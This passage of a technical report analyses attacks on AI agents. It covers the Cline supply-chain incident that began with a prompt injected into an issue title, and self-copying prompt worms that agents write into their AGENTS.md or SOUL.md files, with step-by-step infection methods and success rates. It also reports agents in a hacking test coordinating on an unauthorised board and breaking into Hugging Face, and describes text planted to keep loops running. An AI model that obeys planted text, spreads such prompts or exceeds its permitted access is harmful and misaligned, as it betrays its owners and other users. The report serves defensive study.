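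Automatic reviewers reduce the number of requests a person has to check. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions. The tests by He and colleagues show how such a reviewer can mistake an attacker's request for the user's approval. The tests used version 2.1.210, and Anthropic added a review of messages between agents in version 2.1.222, so the results may not apply to current versions.

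OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged Li and colleagues' findings, and newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the reported problems. Li and colleagues also want companies to publish a list of everything their harnesses load, with the role each source receives. This list would help defenders find risky files, but it would not stop a harness from presenting a tool result as a user's request. To prevent that, the harness would have to record where text came from and keep that label when it passes the text to a sub-agent, a stored goal or a reviewer.

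## The Cline attack, from an issue title to a published package

On 17 February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line program from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, also got a second agent, OpenClaw. The theft that made this possible probably began with a third agent, which Cline's developers had set up to answer bug reports. Unlike most of the attacks described so far, which researchers demonstrated on their own test systems, this one reached a company's customers.

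### The agent that sorted bug reports

People report bugs in a GitHub project by opening an "issue", which has a title and a description. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow to sort new issues. A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs on a temporary machine. This one started Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 to read each issue and write a first response.

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the settings that made this dangerous. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could also edit files, browse the web and run any shell command, although sorting issues requires little more than reading files and a few GitHub functions.

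Adnan Khan, a security researcher, tried an attack on a copy of the project. In an issue title, he claimed that a tool had failed and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can automatically run a script that comes with it, so Claude started the attacker's code without seeing what it did. Khan reports that Claude complied in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many he made.

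The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, reports that the workflow could read the project and write to issues but could not change the code. The only secret directly exposed was an Anthropic API key.

### From the agent to the publishing credentials

A separate workflow built and published a preview version of Cline every night. To save time, it took some packages from a cache, a store of files left over from earlier builds. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, says the two workflows were linked because they used the same name for a cached folder. According to Khan and Rizwan, the problem is broader, because a workflow can write to the project's cache even if its own job never uses caching.

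A workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache grows too large. Someone who controlled the issue-sorting machine could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly build would load these and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the publishing tokens, which work like passwords for programs. The attack became easier in November 2025, when GitHub began clearing oversized caches more than once a day.

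The preview tokens also worked for regular releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, Cline used the same package for preview and regular versions. Cline told Khan that regular releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that requirement applied only to the release workflow, so anyone with a token could publish directly to the registry.

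### Khan's report and the other actor

Khan found the vulnerability and reported it privately, but someone else attacked Cline. The two sequences of events overlap:

| Date | Khan and Cline | Unknown actor or actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the vulnerability to Cline | – |
| 28 January | – | An account opens an issue with a malicious title |
| 31 January to 3 February | – | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests altered caches |
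| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent and starts replacing tokens | – |
| 10 February | Khan forwards the anonymous claim to Cline | Someone emails Khan, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials |
| 17 February | Cline publishes a clean version and revokes the exposed token | Someone publishes the unauthorised version |

Khan wrote to Cline several times in January and February but got no substantive reply. After he went public, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces his statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own project.

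But his test copy was publicly visible. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from an archive of GitHub activity. The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, and its title closely resembled his tests. The account's owner closed it within about five minutes and renamed it "user error". Bargury concludes that this person had found Khan's test copy and did not get the idea from the article.

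Bargury is highly confident that the same person stole the npm token and published the unauthorised version. The issue is well documented, but the later steps are less certain. The scripts that the title would have led Claude to run are gone, and Khan could not tell whether the suspicious build failures began with the issue-sorting agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Rizwan likewise describes the cache route as one an attacker could have used.

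If the thief did use this route, the timing suggests the theft happened before Khan's article was published. Afterwards, they would have had only half an hour to take over the agent, and a nightly build would have had to run before Cline removed caching from its publishing workflows. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after disclosure, but the agent was gone by then, and the actor instead used a token on 17 February.

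That token still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page for the organisation, but that page did not list the exposed token. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had revoked every old publishing credential.

### What reached users

The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes later, but Cline did not publish a clean version until 11:23 a.m. It marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later.

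StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads during those eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). This is close to the package's normal traffic, since the security company Socket put its weekly downloads at around 90,000, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

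The known harm was small. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and installing it did not start its background service. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data, and Cline's audit found no other unauthorised releases. The official advisory also rated the incident as low severity.

Bargury objects to this rating because an outsider had gained the ability to publish software under Cline's name. SafeDep notes that the same script could have installed a program that steals passwords. Snyk imagines a worse case, an attacker publishing a malicious version of the editor extension, which has more than five million installs. That would have required one of the extension tokens, which Cline had successfully replaced on 9 February. The low rating reasonably describes the damage, but it barely reflects what the holder of the token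 could have done.

Bargury and SafeDep think the release was probably a proof of concept. OpenClaw is an odd choice for one, because it can run commands and read files. Snyk quotes security researcher Yuval Zacharia, who observed that an attacker who can send prompts to such an agent does not need to write malware. There is no evidence that anyone sent prompts to these copies.

### One model, one injection

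Assuming the thief took the suspected route, the attack needed a language model at only one step:

| Step | Carried out by | Language model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the issue title into a command | Claude | Yes |
| Replace files in the cache | The attacker's script | No |
| Load the altered files and expose the tokens | The nightly build | No |
| Publish version 2.3.0 | The person holding the token | No |
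| Install OpenClaw | npm | No |

Under this report's definitions, the incident was neither a loop nor a chain, because no step needed two models and no model's output returned to Claude. The cache carried code from one workflow to another, but the second workflow had no model to read it.

Bargury summarises the incident as an agent compromised by an agent to deploy an agent. Three agents were involved, but only Claude acted as one. Cline was the product whose package someone altered, and the model behind it read none of the attacker's text. OpenClaw was the software that the altered package installed. The attack would have worked the same way if Cline and OpenClaw had been conventional programs.

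Khan, Rizwan and Snyk instead describe the Cline attack as a combination of known techniques: prompt injection, cache poisoning and credential theft. Bargury's own evidence supports them. A day before targeting Cline, the same account had tried to attack a test project belonging to the software company New Relic. It hid a command in the name of a code branch, which an ordinary script then passed to the shell. That attack needed no language model but exploited the same mistake of letting an outsider's text lead to a command on a build machine.

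Without a model that could run commands, the issue title would have been harmless, because the Cline workflow put it into Claude's prompt and not into a shell command. Khan argues that outsiders previously needed a code contribution, a maintainer's account or a flaw in the pipeline to get into a build system, and that agents with broad tools give them an easier way in.

The formula from the first section doesn't cover this attack, because it only tracks text passed from model to model. If the attacker's text reaches only Claude, then $R(u)$ contains only Claude, and the ceiling on the attacker's gains is what Claude is permitted to do. Claude could not publish anything, yet the attacker apparently obtained a publishing token. To cover the attack, the graph also needs an arrow from a model to any program that will load or run something the model can write. The nightly build then belongs to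 $R(u)$, and its tokens count towards the ceiling. The graph needs the same kind of arrow between coding agents that change each other's configuration.

### How common the entry point is

In April 2026, researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University disclosed similar attacks on three other agents that work on GitHub projects. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The attackers put their text in titles, issues or comments, and the agents leaked credentials through GitHub itself. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control". The first two agents started automatically, but a maintainer had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot.

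Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) then searched for the problem on a larger scale in *Comment and Control*. Their software examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and identified 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, involving 15 widely used components for running agents. This is 3.7% of the sample, but the rate among workflows that use an agent must be higher, because the sample also included workflows that don't. The software ran the attacks on private copies with fake secrets.

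*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers only workflows with AI components and reports 496 confirmed exploitable cases among 13,392 workflows, also about 3.7%. The studies selected workflows differently and used different criteria, so the match is a coincidence and neither figure reliably estimates the rate across GitHub. Both studies show that Cline's mistake was not unusual.

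Part of the reason may be that few components help developers avoid it. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable components marketed as AI-assisted and found that only 21 had an explicit setting for who may start them. The share is very low even without the roughly 300 components that did not use a language model.

Most of these workflows contain a single agent, as far as the studies describe them. Wang and colleagues also found cases where an ordinary script acts on the agent's answer. In OpenAI's Codex project, for example, Codex read new issues and chose labels, and a script applied them. An outsider who influenced the answer could influence what the script did, without a second model.

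### Repairs to the agent, the cache and the credentials

Cline removed the agent. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. A model with those limits might still follow a planted instruction, but it could not run an attacker's program.

Other vendors made smaller changes. Google added warnings to Gemini's instructions, and Anthropic blocked one command used in the demonstration. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change removed the underlying problem, although he had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix. Fendley and colleagues found that blocking particular commands often leaves other commands available that have the same effect.

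Restricting who can start an agent is another option. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in software projects, tested Cline as an issue-answering agent. An issue worded as a routine diagnostic request got Cline to reveal the names of the owner's private projects. The study recommends letting only members and owners start the agent, while outsiders can still open issues. This would have blocked the direct route in the Cline attack. But a maintainer might still start the agent on an issue containing hidden instructions, or an attacker might edit the issue after the maintainer has checked it.

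Cline also stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. If it had done so from the start, even an attacker with full control of Claude could not have reached the publishing tokens by this route. The change makes builds somewhat slower, and it does not protect secrets on the agent's own machine, such as the Anthropic key.

Cline replaced its long-lived npm tokens with OpenID Connect, which lets GitHub confirm to the registry that a publishing request comes from a particular workflow. Each version now carries a signed record of the source code and workflow that produced it. Plate advises maintainers to also turn off publishing with traditional tokens, and users to be suspicious if a package's signed record disappears. An attacker who gets code into the publishing workflow might still be able to publish, so the cache repair is still necessary.

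Khan had also recommended separate publishing identities for preview and regular versions, which would limit what a stolen preview token could do. Cline now checks that an old credential has stopped working before it considers the replacement complete. This check would have mattered most in February. Cline had removed the agent and the caches by the 17th, but neither change could stop someone who held a working token.

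## Prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

The issue title in the Cline attack had to work on only one model. To reach many agents, an attacker could write a separate instruction for each, as Kaplan did for Claude Code and Codex, or write a single self-copying prompt. A self-copying prompt is an injected instruction that makes a model repeat the instruction in its output, so the next model to read that output receives it too. Security researchers compare such prompts to worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

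The prompt keeps spreading only if four things happen at every agent. The harness must put it into the agent's context, and the model must obey it. The model's output must then reproduce the instruction well enough for another model to act on it, and some channel must deliver that output to an agent that doesn't have the instruction yet. In the ServiceNow attack, the agents read and obeyed the planted ticket, but the stolen description replaced the instruction, so no copy was left to spread.

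Most self-copying prompts also include a payload, such as an order to send out a file. An agent may pass on the prompt without executing the payload, or the reverse.

A self-copying prompt needs several contexts to move between, but they can all belong to the same model. Identical models may even help the attacker, since wording that works on one agent will probably work on the rest. The prompt can also spread down a chain of agents without returning to an earlier one.

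### Morris II and Prompt Infection

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described the first well-known example, Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents (here, the user's emails) and adds the relevant ones to the model's context.

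Schneier on Security (2024) quotes Nassi's explanation of how such a prompt spreads. The attacker sends an email containing the prompt, and the email enters the assistant's database. Later, the user asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve the email. The model then writes an answer that includes the prompt and personal data from the user's emails. If the assistant uses that answer to reply to someone else, the answer enters that person's database, where another assistant may retrieve it.

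Cohen and colleagues demonstrated two payloads, sending spam and stealing personal data. They used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that can also read images. Some tests put the prompt in text and others put it in an image. TechSpot reports that they ran the worm on an isolated email server. Reading is the least certain step in this design, because the email does nothing until the software retrieves it, and the attacker doesn't control what the user asks. Delivery is easier, because the database stores whatever arrives.

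Later in 2024, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari) studied prompts that copy themselves among several agents inside one product. The prompt had four parts: an order to drop the original task, instructions for agents with different roles, a space for data that agents filled in as the prompt passed through them, and an order to reproduce the whole text.

The prompt needed three kinds of agent to steal data. A web-reading agent picked it up from a page and passed it on. A database agent added internal records to the data space, and a coding agent wrote a program to send those records to the attacker. Every agent received the same text and followed the part meant for its role.

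Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages. They compared a prompt that ordered agents to copy it with one that only told the first agent to pass a command to the second. When every agent saw the full message history, the attacker's text reached all of them without being copied. Copying still raised the success of scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14% for GPT-4o, and roughly tripled it for GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history from the agents before them, the prompt without the copying order rarely got past the second agent, but the copying prompt could reach further.

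Copying can also make an attack less effective. In data theft with a shared history and more than three agents, the plain prompt did about 8% better on average than the self-copying one. Lee and Tiwari think this is because each agent had to reproduce a long text as well as do its part in the theft, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. When it failed on GPT-4o, the model had usually ignored the prompt (66% of cases, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 was more likely to garble the copy or do nothing. Lee and Tiwari conclude that GPT-4o is better at recognising attacks but more dangerous once compromised. The claim about danger fits their results, but the claim about recognition is doubtful because the 66% appears to be a share of failed attacks, and GPT-4o had fewer of those.

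Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started with the prompt in its system instructions. Each agent could recall only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A model rated importance and gave the prompt an average of 1.94 out of 10, so agents recalled other memories instead and the spread ended after about three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a request for the rating model to give the top score, the rating rose to 10 and the prompt reached every agent. This took an average of 4.7 turns with 10 agents and about 10.7 with 50.

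Anything that grows by doubling takes fewer turns per agent to spread through a larger group. If each agent talks to one other agent per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so the prompt needs at least four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50. Lee and Tiwari describe the spread as more efficient in larger towns because it took fewer turns per agent, but the spread in the larger town was further from this minimum.

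As a defence, Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name in front of every agent's message, so that the next model could tell it had not come from the user. This lowered the attack's success by only 5%. When they also told agents never to modify the user's instructions, success fell to 3%. Combining the name with a special symbol that marked agents' text blocked every attack. The symbol alone had also seemed to work perfectly, but 76% of attacks succeeded after they rewrote the prompt to neutralise it. They wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated prompts might get past such defences.

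Worms can also spread through code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares prompt-injection attacks by the stages they complete. It describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that stored its prompt in code repositories, which also carried the prompt between coding assistants. Two of the three worms it compares completed five stages, the best result of any category, but three is a very small sample.

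### AgentWorm

Morris II and Prompt Infection left the agents' own instructions unchanged. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) built a worm that gets agents to write it into the files their harness loads at every start. One coding agent influenced another through the same kind of file.

They chose OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. People run their own copies, which can interact with other agents on chat services and social networks. The project's own data showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each copy has an AGENTS.md instruction file and a SOUL.md file that describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw adds both to the system prompt at the start of each session.

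The infection proceeds as follows:

1. An infected agent welcomes a new agent to a shared chat and presents the worm as part of the normal set-up.
2. The new agent saves the text in its AGENTS.md. One part goes into the list of start-up steps, and another becomes a standing rule to send the text to others in the chat.
3. At the next start, OpenClaw loads the file, and the agent carries out the payload.
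4. When the agent next replies to someone in a shared chat, the standing rule leads it to send the text on.

Zhang and colleagues describe the infection as starting from a single message, but the infected agent had up to eight turns to persuade its target and could make up to three attempts. If the target hesitated, the infected agent offered further reasons. In one version, it also asked the target to paste back the edited file, compared it with the original word by word, and sent corrections. The infected agent could therefore use the return path, the target's replies, to repair a bad copy.

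An infected agent could deliver the worm's text in three ways, by sending it directly, sharing a link to a page that contained it, or recommending a malicious "skill", an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. The worm carried one of three payloads, which collected information about the computer, used up its resources, or fetched new instructions from an address the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues tried every combination of delivery method and payload 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. They set up the first infected agent, the web pages and the skills in advance, and the agents made the remaining decisions themselves.

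| Model | Saved the text | Ran the payload after a restart | Passed the text on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The worm completed all three stages in 63% of trials overall. It succeeded most often through skills, at 82%, compared with 55% through direct text and 51% through links. Skills worked at least 87% of the time against four of the models, but only 53% of the time against Kimi. Further attempts raised the success rate considerably against most models, so a test that stops at the first refusal would underestimate the risk.

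Models apparently take into account what a worm's text asks them to do. When GLM-5 received the text directly, the worm succeeded in 62% of trials with the payload that collected information, but in only 16% with the one that fetched new instructions. These results, reported by Zhang and colleagues, contradict their claim that success depended entirely on the route and not on the payload.

Once an agent had saved the text, it never removed it. In all 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts. The payload ran again in 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

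The worm also spread beyond the second agent. In chains of up to five steps, it travelled an average of 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through links, but only 3.0 as direct text. A link or a skill leads every agent to the same file, so the copies are identical. With direct text, each model had to write the message out again, and the wording weakened along the way, for example from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion.

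The tests probably overstate how well the worm would spread in real use. The agents ran on one computer and communicated through a simulated chat service with little other traffic. On a real service, other messages might bury the worm's text, or a person might notice an agent asking others to edit their files. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points. However, they kept the worm's wording fixed, and an attacker could adapt it to a model that resists.

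Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes, another agent with similar files. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands, and it blocked the original payloads every time. After they rewrote the payloads to avoid the patterns Hermes looks for, the worm succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw with the same model.

#### Defences against AgentWorm

Many OpenClaw users write warnings into their agents' files. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of warning, based on published examples, with four of the models. Without a warning, the worm succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and adding an instruction to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%. The strictest version, which also told agents not to change their own files at outsiders' request, lowered it to 37%. Once an agent is infected, the warning and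 the worm are in the same set of trusted instructions, and models often followed the worm's more specific steps.

OpenClaw also has controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped all three payloads, but agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool, which the restriction doesn't cover. An owner might not notice that the agent was still infecting others, and a payload that needs no commands could still do harm.

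Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, because any change to AGENTS.md disappeared at the end of the session. That would presumably also erase useful changes an agent made to its own instructions, which some users may want to keep. Zhang and colleagues found 36 backup configurations and 14 active ones on GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on or commands restricted. People who publish their settings may be less cautious, so this is weak evidence about users in general. Security can also be tiresome, and one user reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to the approval system.

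### Mind Viruses

AgentWorm's text looked like set-up instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether one agent could also persuade another to spread a belief or a habit. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the team tested models from Anthropic and other companies.

The researchers had Kimi K2.5 write several versions of the self-copying prompts, test how well each one spread, and revise the best. They chose Kimi because Claude models refused to do this. The process favours prompts containing an open request to be passed on, so the study provides less evidence about subtler ones.

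#### Beliefs in a team of programmers

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One could only message the others, and its system prompt contained one of four beliefs: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as infected only if its private memory file clearly advocated that belief at the end.

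The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The benign beliefs spread more widely. In one run, Haiku agents took up the cause of whales and started writing software to translate whale calls. Infected Gemini agents often planned to convert or "purge" teammates, but they rarely took seriously harmful actions. They probed the server they were running on in only one of 20 trials.

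Adoption was low when the first agent could message only one teammate, who then had to convince the others. Most texts had spread because the first agent kept contacting everyone itself. An experiment with a fully connected team can therefore make a text look contagious when one persistent agent is responsible for nearly all of its spread.

#### Actions passed along a chain

The second experiment required the text to survive without its original sender. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their contexts. If the second agent was infected, the researchers paired it with a fresh one and repeated the process. As in OpenClaw, each agent had a SOUL.md file that the harness added to its system prompt.

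Most of the texts in this experiment asked for actions, from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting files or installing software from an unknown source. On Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, the best versions spread from one agent to the next at a fairly steady rate. However, a text that asked agents to send out secrets failed repeatedly on Haiku.

Agents that saved the text in SOUL.md infected 55% of the agents they met next, compared with only 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mainly because the second group didn't mention it to anyone after the restart. The file still existed, but the harness didn't put it into their context. The prompt also died out in the simulated town when agents had it in memory but didn't recall it.

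Resistance varied by model and by task. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the text in its own SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when it started with an empty SOUL.md. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the first experiment but was about as vulnerable to these actions as the smaller Haiku. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will resist a given kind of text, and so is its resistance to another kind.

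The agents' setup also affected how the text spread. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were easier to infect. Those with programming tasks spread the text less, mostly because infected agents focused on their tasks and failed to pass it on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them trust messages less, and infections fell.

#### What a warning did

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a short paragraph to SOUL.md, describing self-spreading ideas and telling agents not to comply with a request to do something and pass it on. With this warning, none of the action texts spread. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text from their files.

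This result may have occurred because the existing texts were poorly suited to the warning, so the researchers tried to create new ones that would get past it. They tested more than 150 on Haiku over 15 rounds of revision. None spread beyond one agent, and only one spread even that far with any regularity, succeeding about 5% of the time. Its wording was much subtler. It presented the cryptocurrency advertisement as a harmless marker for checking that files had survived a restart, and it presented copying the text as a practical tip to share with colleagues.

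Subtle wording makes an attacker's text harder to recognise, but an agent that receives only a gentle suggestion to share the text may not pass it on. In the experiments with beliefs, vague texts also changed as agents retold them. For example, a text about American dominance turned into a statement that the agents' existence depends on the Linux systems they run on. The versions that lasted included an order to copy them word for word, which is the kind of order the warning describes. Papadopoulos and colleagues concede that a better jailbreak, a text that gets a model to disregard its rules, might overcome this.

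The warning worked far better here than similar ones did against AgentWorm. It described the copying behavior, while the AgentWorm warnings were about untrusted content and protected files. But this wording may not be the main reason, because the studies also used different models, and AgentWorm could spread through skills and try again after a refusal. Nobody has tested this warning against AgentWorm.

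#### Looking for real cases

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their texts failed to spread there because agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash, but only when the text got an agent to run an installation script. The script overwrote the agent's SOUL.md and then did the copying itself, like an ordinary computer worm.

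They searched about 700,000 posts from the real Moltbook, up to March 2026, and found around 2,000 that seemed to be trying to spread something. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The clearest example asked agents to post in a certain forum and to include the same request in all their future posts. Seven accounts posting on a regular schedule produced most of the activity. A few other agents joined in, but the request didn't spread beyond them, and nearly all of them stopped when the seven did.

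### When a prompt spreads and when it dies out

Whether a self-copying prompt keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, $R$. (It has nothing to do with $R(u)$, the set of reachable models in earlier sections.) If an infected agent contacts $c$ agents that don't have the prompt, and each contact transmits it with probability $p$, then

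$$R = c \times p.$$

If $R$ is above 1, each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last. If it is below 1, the generations shrink and the prompt dies out.

Suppose an agent reads a message with probability 0.9, obeys the instruction in it with probability 0.5, and passes on a working copy with probability 0.8. With five contacts,

$$R = 5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.8.$$

One infected agent infects 1.8 others on average, those infect 3.24 more, and those infect about 5.8. If a warning halves an agent's chance of obeying to 0.25, $R$ falls to 0.9. The prompt will then die out, but it will still infect an average of $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ agents, including the first.

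These numbers are made up, but they show that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves $R$. A company could reduce reading by keeping external text out of agents' contexts, reduce obedience by choosing a more resistant model, or reduce the number of contacts by letting agents write to fewer others.

The calculation assumes that the steps and contacts are independent. Suppose instead that an agent passes the prompt to all five contacts four times in five, and otherwise to none. $R$ is still 1.8, but the chance that the spread dies out early rises from about one in six to one in three. Agents that run the same model are also likely to respond to the prompt in the same way. An average obedience of 0.5 could mean that every agent complies half the time, or that half the agents nearly always comply and the rest almost never do. In the second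 case, the prompt could take over the compliant half and leave the rest of the system untouched.

The formula also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, which is rarely true of companies' systems. An orchestrator may read from and write to dozens of workers that never talk to each other. This makes the orchestrator more likely to be infected and lets it infect more agents, so a prompt can spread widely even if the average agent has few contacts. Finally, the formula assumes that later agents transmit the prompt as well as the first. The subtle cryptocurrency text infected 5% of warned agents but never got past the first new agent. More contacts for that agent would not have helped it spread, although at a 5% infection rate the formula predicts spread once each agent has more than 20 contacts.

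Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate how AgentWorm would spread. They assume five contacts and multiply by the share of trials in which all three stages succeeded, which gives an $R$ of 4.2 for MiniMax and 2.0 for Kimi. This share can be too low because an agent can spread the worm without running its payload. The error is clearest when OpenClaw restricts commands. No payload runs, so their formula gives an $R$ of zero, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, which gives an $R$ of 3.5 with five contacts.

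The figure of five contacts is also an assumption, and it covers only one round of interaction. An agent that stays infected for many rounds has many more contacts, so quick cleaning reduces $R$ too. In the researchers' model of 40,000 agents, 95% to 97% end up infected at any one time if owners clean 5% of infected agents per round. If owners clean half, the figure falls to between 37% and 58%. These projections come from a simple model in which every agent has the same number of contacts, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to actual OpenClaw users.

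Return paths matter most after a clean-up, because an agent that someone has just cleaned can catch the prompt again from one it infected earlier, as with coding agents that rewrite each other's settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that owners may therefore have to reset most of the infected agents at once. But a small loop soon runs out of new agents to infect, so $R$ describes only the early growth well. A team of six can have at most six infected agents.

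### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No outside attacker planted a prompt, so this was not a prompt injection. METR's totals don't by themselves show that the messages caused agents to join. Agents in the same test could have reached the same idea separately, and some may have used the board only to coordinate after joining. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what each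 agent had read before it joined, and ideally how similar agents behaved without access to the board.

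## Loops that are kept from stopping

A self-copying prompt brings more agents into an attack. Planted text can also keep the same agents working after they should have stopped, so that their owner pays for unnecessary work. This can happen with a single agent, because a model that calls a tool and reads the result is already in a loop with the tool. Two agents can also keep each other going, and a limit on either one may not end the conversation.

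### How a loop ends

A harness can stop a loop after a fixed number of rounds, when a test passes, or when the model judges that the task is complete. Many harnesses combine these. Zarar's script for repairing unreliable tests, for example, used both a test and a fixed limit. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking with a user, the agent ends its turn by calling a "finish" tool or asking the user a question. If it does neither within 15 messages, the harness makes it give a final answer from what it has.

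*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses let the model decide when to stop. Some ask the model whether the task is complete, while others treat a reply without a tool call as the end. The paper says most products use one of these methods. A test is harder to manipulate, but it requires a result that software can check, such as whether a program runs correctly, and software can't check whether an agent has read enough about a historical event.

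Systems with several models can have a stop rule for the whole group. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulated jury stops deliberating after three consecutive voting rounds with no changed votes, or after 150 turns. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between models, uses a separate model that reads the last few messages and decides whether the conversation should end.

Agents can misjudge when to stop even when there is no attacker. *EDGE* (2026), a method for tracing errors in multi-agent systems, uses a list of common failures that includes "Unaware of Termination Conditions". An attacker can make this failure more likely by planting text in the context the model uses to decide whether to stop. The text can recommend consulting one more source or doing a second check, which is good advice for many tasks. A filter that looks for harmful requests, such as requests for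 a file or a password, therefore has little to detect.

### What extra rounds cost

Under the append rule, the model reads the whole growing context again in every round. Suppose that the context starts with $c$ tokens and each round adds $m$. The model reads $c$ tokens in the first round, $c + m$ in the second and $c + (k-1)m$ in round $k$. Over $n$ rounds, it reads

$$nc + m\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

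tokens in total. With $c = 2{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000$, ten rounds read 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens, and 36 rounds read 72,000 + 630,000 = 702,000. The loop runs for 3.6 times as many rounds, but the model reads about 10.8 times as much. What the model writes grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, if each reply is about the same length.

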